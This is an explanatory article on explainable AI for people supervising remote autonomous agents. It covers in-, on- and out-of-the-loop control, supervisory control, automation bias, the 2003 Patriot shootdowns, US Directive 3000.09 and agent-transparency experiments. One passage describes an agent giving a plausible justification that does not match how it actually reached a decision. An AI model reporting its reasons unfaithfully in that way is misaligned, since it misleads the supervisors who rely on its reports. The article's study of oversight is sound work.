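# Explainable AI for supervising remote autonomous agents: the human on the loop

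## In, on or out of the loop: what a remote supervisor does and needs to know

Explainable AI is a family of methods that give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. Much of the research concerns single predictions, such as why a program marked a medical scan as suspicious. Autonomous agents raise a further problem because they act, often for hours and out of sight. For example, a drone might search a valley, an underwater vehicle might survey a pipeline, or a program on a distant server might work through a long task. The supervisor is the person who remains responsible for what the agent does. This person watches the agent, steps in when something goes wrong, and learns about it mainly from its reports.

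If the reports don't explain why a robot did something odd, the supervisor will make up a reason, which may not match what happened inside the machine. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, reviewed a decade of papers on agents that explain their behaviour, and pointed to people's habit of crediting machines with beliefs and intentions. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, note that even a valid manoeuvre can confuse an operator into aborting a mission.

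### One question, three arrangements

How important explanations are depends on how the person and the machine divide control. The possible arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to decide or approve. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead unless the person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the agent goes ahead and the person cannot stop it during the task.

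A drone is searching a riverbank for a missing walker when its camera software marks a shape among the reeds as a person. The drone is programmed to leave its search pattern and follow. With a human in the loop, it hovers, sends the picture and waits for the supervisor to respond. If the supervisor has stepped away, it is still hovering when the battery runs low. With a human on the loop, the drone starts following and reports this to the supervisor. If the supervisor sees that the shape is a deer, they can send the drone back to its pattern. If they are looking elsewhere, a stretch of bank goes unsearched without their knowing. With a human out of the loop, the drone follows the deer and the search team finds out after the drone lands.

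A supervisor can go from on the loop to out of the loop without any change to the drone's software. If the drone flies behind a ridge and loses its radio link, the supervisor's override button stops working. The US Department of Defense addressed this case in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected, must not start choosing its own targets when an unmanned platform loses communications.

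Military usage of these terms also varies. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted armed robots into the same three categories, but grouped some on-the-loop weapons with the out-of-the-loop ones because their human supervision was too limited to count. The Pentagon classed on-the-loop weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon and called them "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", according to Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the 2023 update kept this broad definition. Under it, a weapon that selects and engages targets after activation counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

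Researchers on civilian robots also disagree about the terms. Gavriilidis and two co-authors at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where several of the systems for explaining remote vehicles were developed, want humans "kept in the loop" and able to intervene as necessary when vessels pick their own behaviours. An earlier Heriot-Watt paper, *Keep Me in the Loop* by Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), concerns underwater vehicles that may depart from the provisional plan at any time without asking. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, reserve "in the loop" for systems in which a human makes the plans and approves the actions, and use "on the loop" for a machine that makes and enacts its own decisions under supervision. By the do-nothing test, the Heriot-Watt vehicles are on the loop, although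 both Heriot-Watt papers use the phrase "in the loop".

### Supervisory control

Human-on-the-loop supervision is older than the term. Laboratory experiments in the 1960s showed that when the signal is delayed, a person steering a remote mechanical arm makes a small movement, waits for the picture to catch up, and moves again. Every wait lengthens the job. Engineers got around this by putting a computer at the remote end, where it could correct small errors immediately while the distant person gave it goals.

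Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this division of work under the name supervisory control, and undersea vehicles were among the early applications. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators control such vehicles at different degrees of automation. The ten-step scale now named after Sheridan and Verplank is usually cited in a later restatement. At step five, the computer acts if the person approves. At step six, it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts, so the border between in the loop and on the loop runs between these two steps. From step seven, the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at step seven, only on request at step eight, and only if it determines that it should at step nine. At step ten, it ignores the person altogether.

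*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came out of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in its strict sense. People set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting, and sensing the effect of its action. The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Small adjustments recur within seconds or minutes, while lessons feed back into planning over much longer periods. The simplest example of an intervention in the book is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors close, and this attendant is on the loop by the do-nothing test.

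The workshop also identified the problem that explainable AI would later take up. If a computer uses options that its supervisor does not know about, and gives no explanation, the supervisor will think the action is an error. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that the display should give all the information that suits a particular decision "but no more", because a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system. They were also unsure that openness brings trust. They argued that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator with too little trust wastes time checking low-level functions or takes the job back. They also cited a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer even though they had ready evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

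### What distance changes

A remote supervisor has only the screen, without the sounds, movements and surroundings that would contradict a wrong report on the factory floor. People also trusted robots less when the robots were out of sight than when they were in the room, according to studies cited in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019).

The communication link also limits what a supervisor can know. Underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which carries far less data than radio, and Robb and colleagues report that the vehicle often cannot send everything an operator would need for an informed decision. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 bits a second, a 200-character sentence takes under two seconds to send, while a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than thirteen minutes. The supervisor can therefore quickly receive a message such as "obstacle ahead, going round",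 but not the picture needed to check it.

Delay decides whether being on the loop means anything. An intervention works only if

link delay + time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to send the command < time to harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search drone is flying at 10 metres a second and turns towards a hospital's no-fly zone 400 metres away. It will reach the zone in 40 seconds. The report takes 2 seconds to arrive, the supervisor needs 8 to notice it, 10 to read it and 5 to decide, and the command takes 2 to reach the drone. The total is 27 seconds, which leaves 13 to spare. If the message is instead a full paragraph that takes 25 seconds to read, the total is 42 seconds, and the command arrives too late even though the supervisor is better informed. An explanation can also reduce the time needed, because a clear reason speeds up the decision, and increase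 the time available. If the drone announces its turn 20 seconds beforehand, the supervisor has 60 seconds instead of 40.

One person often watches several agents, which is much of the economic appeal of autonomy. Sheridan and Hennessy described this "fanning out" of control, in which one supervisor with a computer serves many lower-level systems. A common estimate of how far it can go uses two quantities: neglect time, which is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor spends on it at each visit. Then

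number of agents ≈ (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose an agent can run unattended for 600 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One person can serve 630 / 30 = 21 such agents. If reading explanations raises the interaction time to 60 seconds, the number falls to 660 / 60 = 11. To get back to 21, the explanations would have to make it safe to leave each agent alone for 1,200 seconds, twice as long.

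Even 11 is an optimistic estimate, because the formula assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. Mist in a valley affects every drone there, and their messages all arrive within the same minute. A fleet that one person can manage on an average afternoon may be far too large to manage during the few minutes when supervision matters.

### Situation awareness and how supervisors lose it

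Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what a supervisor has to keep in mind. Robb and colleagues quote the widely used definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. For the search drone, the supervisor perceives that drone 3 has slowed and dropped to 15 metres, comprehends that it did so because its camera detected mist, and projects that at this speed its battery will run out before it has covered its sector.

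A map with moving icons helps a remote supervisor perceive the situation, and an agent's reasons help the supervisor comprehend it. Those reasons may be the only way to comprehend it, since nobody at the control station can see the mist. Projecting what will happen next requires forecasts, so a model of transparency levels used in military experiments adds expected outcomes to goals and reasons.

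Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing evidence against it, undermines supervision, and approval steps do not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, participants gave reports in ordinary language, a software agent translated each into a formal notation that people and machines could read, and the participant accepted or rejected the result. Although participants were in the loop for every item, some accepted wrong versions. The researchers suggest automation bias and complacency as the reason, since the agent was right 92% of the time. That remains a hypothesis, because a participant who found the notation hard to read would have made the same mistakes. It is plausible, though, because someone who accepted everything from such an agent would be right 92% of the time, and careful checking would make a difference only in the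 other 8% of cases.

Passive monitoring can leave a supervisor poorly prepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. One of these is watching for rare faults, which people do badly over long stretches. Another is taking over when the automation fails, which requires skills that fade without practice and an understanding of the process that the operator has had little chance to build. As automation improves, operators take over less often, so they are less prepared when it does fail, and by then the failure is probably an unusual one.

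Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, though it affects people who are formally on the loop. The override works and the link is up, but the supervisor no longer understands the situation well enough to use them. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, list complacency, over-trust and surprise at what the automation does as related problems. Robb and colleagues observe that operators take less and less part in the tasks but stay accountable for them, while Agrawal and Cleland-Huang warn that people start to shift moral responsibility onto the machine.

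One proposed remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored degrees of automation between fully manual and fully automatic in a control task, with the idea that people who still do part of the work stay aware of it. This is not always possible under remote supervision, because an underwater vehicle has to deal with an obstacle before anyone ashore knows about it. The other proposed remedy is explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang argue that it can ease both automation bias and loss of awareness, since a supervisor who sees the agent's reasoning can judge whether it fits the situation.

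The argument depends on the supervisor reading explanations critically. Explanations that are nearly always right can lead supervisors to accept them without checking, just as decisions that are nearly always right can, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong decision easier to accept. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations make supervisors more or less likely to catch wrong decisions.

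### How studies measure a supervisor

To test situation awareness with Endsley's freeze technique, the experimenter stops a simulation partway through, asks about the situation at that moment (which vehicle is surveying, how much battery is left, what comes next) and compares the answers with the record. This is more reliable than asking people how aware they felt, because people do not know what they have missed. It is also more reliable than judging by the mission's success, since a capable agent can succeed under a supervisor who has lost track. Robb and colleagues used a similar method and took the accuracy of the answers as a proxy for situation awareness. However, a person can answer every question correctly and still fail to intervene in time, and repeated questions teach participants what to watch.

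Many studies measure workload, the mental demand of a task, with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration after the task. Measuring workload matters in research on explanations because a display can raise both awareness and workload, and a supervisor who copes with the extra reading for twenty minutes in a laboratory may not cope for an eight-hour shift.

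Testing for automation bias needs a different experimental design, because the bias shows only when the machine is wrong. The experimenter lets the agent make mistakes, or plants them, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did in their study of search drones, and counts how many participants notice. Many explanation methods have not been properly tested. Of the 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, a considerable portion were conceptual, lacked an evaluation or tackled fairly simple scenarios.

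### Kinds of explanation

When the drone in the earlier example drops from 40 metres to 15, a supervisor might ask why. The answer would be a causal explanation: the camera detected mist, and flying lower keeps the ground visible. The supervisor might instead ask why the drone descended rather than returning to base. A contrastive explanation has to address that alternative, for instance by stating that the battery is well above the level that triggers a return. The supervisor might also ask what the drone would do if the mist thickened. This calls for a counterfactual explanation, which describes behaviour under conditions that do not hold and may never hold.

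The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that every explanation answers a contrastive question, whether or not anyone states the alternatives. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, a survey by Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), sets out his view that an explanation tells why one possibility came about and not the others. If van Fraassen is right, a supervisor who asks only "why did you do that?" leaves the agent's designer to guess which alternative the supervisor has in mind. Citing the mist answers a supervisor who expected the drone to hold its height, but does little for one who wanted it to go home.

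Different kinds of explanation suit different stages of supervision. Causal explanations suit monitoring, when the supervisor needs to know quickly whether a change is harmless. Contrastive explanations help a supervisor who already has another action in mind and is deciding whether to intervene. Counterfactual explanations are most useful before launch or in quiet periods, because they let the supervisor learn in advance how the agent tends to behave. Explanations can also be part of a debriefing after the task. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) describe an exploring robot that returns and answers its supervisor's questions about the alternatives it considered, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. A debriefing is too late to prevent problems on that mission, but it can improve the instructions for the next.

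A system can send the supervisor explanations unasked or on request. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang chose to send them unasked because flight missions leave little time for questions. Robb and colleagues combined alerts about important events with answers to typed questions. Unasked messages take time to read whether or not the supervisor needs them, and that time multiplies with 20 agents. Explanations on request take no time until somebody asks, but the supervisor first has to notice that there is something to ask about. Over a slow link, the question and its answer also add another round trip before the supervisor can send a command.

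All of this assumes that the explanation is true. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation faithful to the degree that its logic resembles the logic of the algorithm it describes. They distinguish this from a justification, an argument that a decision was correct, which need not reflect how the system reached it. "I descended to keep the ground visible" could be a faithful report, or it could be a plausible account of a descent that a faulty altimeter caused. In the second case, someone on the riverbank would see clear air and become suspicious. The remote supervisor can't check this unless the agent also sends evidence, such as the camera frame in which it detected the mist.

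### When an explanation is unnecessary

Rosenfeld and Richardson think that whether an agent needs to be explainable depends on how much the person and agent cooperate. They see no need when a human fully controls the machine. They regard a teleoperated robot, which a person steers from a distance, as an extension of its operator. When the robot turns left, the operator already knows why, having steered it that way.

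This is convincing for the choice of action, but few remote machines are fully teleoperated. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe a fail-safe in the autopilots of small drones that flies the aircraft back to its launch point when the battery runs low or the signal is lost. A pilot steering by hand knows the reason for every movement until the fail-safe takes over, and then needs to know whether the aircraft turned round because of the battery, the radio or a fault. Rosenfeld and Richardson could fairly reply that a drone with such a fail-safe is not fully teleoperated, but their argument would then cover very few machines.

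Even a truly passive robot can puzzle its operator. If a remote arm does not move, the command may still be on its way, the joint may have jammed, or the picture may be old. The operator needs a diagnosis, but not an account of the robot's reasoning, since there was none. Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as a user's understanding of the agent's logic, which excludes such faults, so this case does not refute their claim that no explanation is needed. But a designer who takes that claim to mean the robot need not report its status will leave the operator unable to tell why the arm has not moved.

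They also claim that an agent at the opposite end of the scale, with full control, needs no explanation, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious. Their example is a program that gives recommendations using a well-established method. For physical agents, how obvious the reason is depends on where the observer is. A walker in the mist can see why a drone is flying lower and slower, but a supervisor 30 kilometres away, looking at an icon and a falling altitude figure, could just as easily attribute the change to a failing motor.

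## Patriot air defence in 2003: judging a computer's classification in seconds

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army crew in Kuwait also had to rely mostly on an icon and a few figures. The crew operated a Patriot battery, a ground-based unit that uses radar to track objects in the sky, software to classify them and missiles to intercept them. During the first two weeks of the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew works near its radar but cannot see the objects it has to judge, so it depends on its screen much as the supervisor of a distant drone does.

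### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado had just begun to descend towards the base, and its descent fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its IFF equipment did not answer.

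The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display now showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire or keep watching. If the symbol was right and they held fire, the missile might destroy their radar and kill them. They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

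Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

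This crew was in the loop by the do-nothing test. The inquiry treated the launch as the crew's decision, and its finding about delay makes sense only if the missile would not have launched unless the crew acted. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which sounds as if the computer fired by itself, but the inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring battery.

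### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 over Iraq as Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying it back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's findings, described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. Believing they had to launch an interceptor quickly, the staff there ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to "launch status". Two interceptors were involved. The investigators did not explain why both batteries had misidentified the aircraft. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a local television investigation, asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded system had contributed. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report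 and decided against disciplinary action.

Accounts differ on whether anyone approved this launch. A Patriot battery can fire automatically or wait for its crew. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* records that the misidentification prompted an operator to fire, which would put the crew in the loop. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the battery was in automatic firing mode, so an order to make the launchers ready was enough to release the missiles. That would put the crew on the loop. The wording that NBC News quoted fits either account.

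### Which causes an explanation could have remedied

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls when it reviewed Patriot's record in the war. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not reliably share what they detected. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel accepted that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design, but conditions in Iraq were different. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

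Those figures affect how much a crew should trust a missile symbol. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, there would be 41 false alarms, and more than four in five symbols would be wrong. The crew would then have good reason to doubt the next symbol, even though the software classified 99.9% of friendly aircraft correctly.

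The British inquiry found further causes in the rules of engagement, the classification criteria, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

An explanation would have helped most by exposing the classification criteria. These covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew could have asked why the system classified the track as a missile and not an aircraft, the answer would have been roughly that it was descending towards them and had not replied to IFF. An aircraft coming in to land with broken IFF equipment would do the same. A counterfactual explanation, such as a warning that a change of course would alter the classification, might have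 helped more, because it would have given the crew a reason to wait for part of their minute. Either explanation could have been perfectly faithful, because the software applied its rules as written. The crew would still have needed time to read it and enough knowledge of local air traffic to see why it mattered.

A more informative display could have addressed only part of the identification failure. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the aircrew did not know about. Like an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft with failed IFF sends no reply to a battery on the ground. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code as well as the encrypted one, but the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes. A display could have shown the crew that they had made only one of two possible checks. The second check might have failed too, since a power fault could disable both,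 but the inquiry concluded that its absence made the accident more likely. The fault itself had to be repaired on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off.

An explanation of the classification could not have given the crew information that the battery lacked. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. At best, the display could have warned the crew that nobody else had confirmed the track. Even confirmation can mislead, as in the F/A-18 case, where two batteries reported a missile and staff at a command centre could reasonably take the second report as support for the first. The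 staff would have needed to know whether the two reports rested on independent evidence. No cause for the error has been published, so it is impossible to tell whether the system's reasons would have revealed the error or repeated it.

Explanations could have made overtrust worse, because a crew with the automation bias that this training encouraged would have taken a list of the criteria a track had met as proof. Practice with false alarms would have been a more direct remedy. The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. The routes and rules of engagement were a separate problem. Planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach, and an explanation that appeared with the missile symbol would have come too late to change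 that.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the 2023 version, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, even when software finds, identifies and prioritises the candidates. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", supervised ones with a human "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones with a human "out of the loop". On these definitions, the Tornado battery was working semi-autonomously, while a Patriot in automatic firing mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

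The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for instance by seeing clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

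These rules would have covered some of what the Tornado crew lacked, since feedback on status could include a warning that IFF codes were missing. But the interface rules do not expressly require the weapon to show its operator the reasons for a particular classification. The directive does require "relevant personnel" to be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data. An engineer at headquarters who can explain the software could meet that requirement even if the Patriot crew saw only a symbol.

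Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. These systems must still follow the design rules, but they skip the extra review even though they leave the least time for a veto. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On a strict reading, a weapon whose operators could never react in time would not count as supervised and would lose the exemption.

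A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2023 text was still current in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The update was due in early September, so a newer edition may differ from the requirements described here.

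In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon's revised policy would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of AI systems that only recommend targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Tornado crew faced something close to the second kind of system. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules. The bill called for human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that it did not detail what that judgment would look like.

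### Whether a rushed veto counts as supervision

Critics of supervised weapons argue that a veto under such time pressure is nominal and rarely changes the outcome. Human Rights Watch took this view when it grouped some on-the-loop weapons with those out of the loop. The Tornado case supports it. The crew had more than a veto, since nothing would fire without them, and they still acted on a false classification. They needed evidence against the computer to overrule it, but their evidence came from the same radar and the same unanswered query that the software had already used. Wrongly holding fire could also have killed the crew or the troops they were protecting, whereas they had no sign that firing would kill anyone. A crew on the loop would have been in an even worse position, because in automatic mode the system launches if they hesitate for a minute.

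But the minute was long enough for waiting to be useful. The inquiry's finding about reclassification suggests that poor training and missing information weakened the crew's judgment at least as much as time pressure did, and an army can change both the training and the information. The Defense Science Board evidently agreed, since it recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions. That remedy has limits, because if ten missiles arrived together and the crew had one minute for all of them, they would have six seconds for each.

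Supporters of the US approach also reply that people can supervise a weapon before it meets a target. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, as the directive uses the term, means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. But 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase could also include limits set beforehand, so the disagreement is partly about whether such limits are enough when nobody can judge the individual attack.

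Earlier decisions could have prevented at least the first shootdown in 2003 without relying on a crew to correct the computer's classification within a minute. Commanders could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile to fit the missiles Iraq was likely to have, or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors.

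The limits people had set beforehand were among the causes of the shootdown. The people who set the criteria, the rules of engagement and the return route had far more than a minute to think. But setting limits is supervision only if those people know how the software will behave within them. Explanations could do more good during planning than during an attack. A planner could have asked how the system would classify a friendly aircraft descending towards Ali Al Salem with failed IFF equipment. A faithful answer would have been "as an anti-radiation missile", leaving time to move the route or change the criteria.

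## Military control-station experiments: showing an agent's goals, reasons and forecasts

The Patriot crew's display in Kuwait showed them a classification but not the criteria behind it. About a decade later, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the SAT model, which sets out what a supervisor's display should show about an agent. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the model and applies it to robots, drones and planning software. The model has shaped much of the later research, including eight of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

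In the best-known of these experiments, students at a simulated control station decided whether to accept an agent's recommended plans for several uncrewed vehicles. Seeing the agent's reasons and forecasts generally helped them accept good advice. There is weaker evidence that it also helped them catch bad advice, which matters more for oversight.

### The three levels of the SAT model

The model's three levels are based on Endsley's account of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it has considered, such as low fuel or a no-fly zone. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those forecasts are. Experimenters usually add the levels one at a time, so a "level 3" display normally contains all three.

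Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separable, whereas Endsley's build on one another, since people cannot comprehend what they have not perceived. A supervisor in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons. Leaving out the reasons saves reading time but removes the part a supervisor can most easily check. A Patriot display that added "impact in 60 seconds" to the missile symbol would have had levels 1 and 3, and it would have given the crew even more reason to fire.

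The model is meant to help people reach calibrated trust, trust that matches how reliable the agent is. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more. If a display shows that an agent often makes mistakes, trust should fall, so a study that reports only higher trust has not shown that its display works.

### One recommendation at each level

Suppose a supervisor guards a naval base with an uncrewed patrol boat and a drone. Radar detects an intruder near the fuel pier. The agent recommends sending the boat, although the drone is closer.

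At level 1, the supervisor sees the boat's position and fuel, the words "send boat to fuel pier" and a dashed line for the route. The supervisor knows what will happen if they approve it, but the choice looks like a mistake.

Level 2 gives the reason: fog covers the pier and the drone's camera cannot see through it. Chen and colleagues describe a way to show this without text. A larger icon means a vehicle can arrive sooner, and a fainter one means its equipment suits the task less well, so the drone's icon would be large but faint. A supervisor who has just heard from a sentry that the fog has lifted can now see that the recommendation is based on a false premise, and send the drone.

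At level 3, the display shows a forecast that the boat will arrive in four to seven minutes and a warning that the fog report is 50 minutes old. The warning helps a supervisor who has not spoken to the sentry by identifying the input that most needs checking.

The way a display presents a forecast also matters. People misread probabilities near 0 or 100%. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it cuts failures from five in a hundred to one. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single figures. They also recommend stating the chance of mission success rather than failure, because people take bigger risks when they think in terms of losses. That advice may be less suitable for oversight, since supervisors could approve a plan more readily when told it is "80% likely to succeed" than when told it is "20% likely to fail".

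### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Chen and colleagues classify a supervisor's decisions using signal detection theory, which separately measures people's ability to tell two things apart and their tendency to say yes. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection. They add a fifth outcome, in which the supervisor rightly overrides the agent but substitutes another bad plan.

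A supervisor who approves every decision without looking scores 100% on hits and zero on correct rejections, the same as an agent with no supervisor. Correct rejections show whether the supervisor can catch the agent's bad decisions, while hits show only how rarely the supervisor blocks good ones.

If the agent is right in a proportion r of cases, and there are only two options to choose from, supervision changes the share of correct outcomes by

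(1 − r) × correct-rejection rate − r × (1 − hit rate).

The first term counts the errors the supervisor fixes, and the second counts the good plans the supervisor spoils. Overall accuracy combines the two. When an agent is usually right, accuracy can rise because people agree with the agent more often, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

### A robot that travels with a squad

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test of the model with 45 college students. The students watched an icon that stood for a ground robot moving with a squad of soldiers, and answered questions about it. All saw whether the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications were in good, average or poor condition. One group of 15 saw nothing else. A second group also saw zones where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might hinder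 the robot, or where conditions would help it. A third group saw those zones, their degree of certainty, and a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route.

The extra information made little difference to situation awareness. On the four questions compared across all groups, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. According to the report's abstract, these differences were not significant. A combined statistical test in the body of the report was significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons between displays were. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

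The gap was far bigger on one question, which asked why the robot's resources had fallen. Students with the basic display scored 31%, against 86% and 79% in the other groups. Boyce and colleagues reasonably left this question out of the three-way comparison because the basic display did not contain the answer. The gap shows that people can read a reason off a screen, but it does not show that they understand the robot any better.

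*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a later study from the same project, in which each participant saw four versions of the display. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with the first two. Their reported workload did not change, and marking which information was uncertain brought no further improvement. In both studies, participants only watched the robot and could not correct it, so the results concern awareness and not intervention.

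### Defending a base with uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students defended a military base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans that differed in speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, and the student chose one. Each student used a display with basic plan information, one that added reasons, and one that added forecasts and uncertainty.

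Students performed best with the fullest display. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, they accepted more of the agent's correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. This is among the best evidence that transparency can improve oversight. But the fullest display introduced forecasts and uncertainty together, so the experiment could not show which of them helped.

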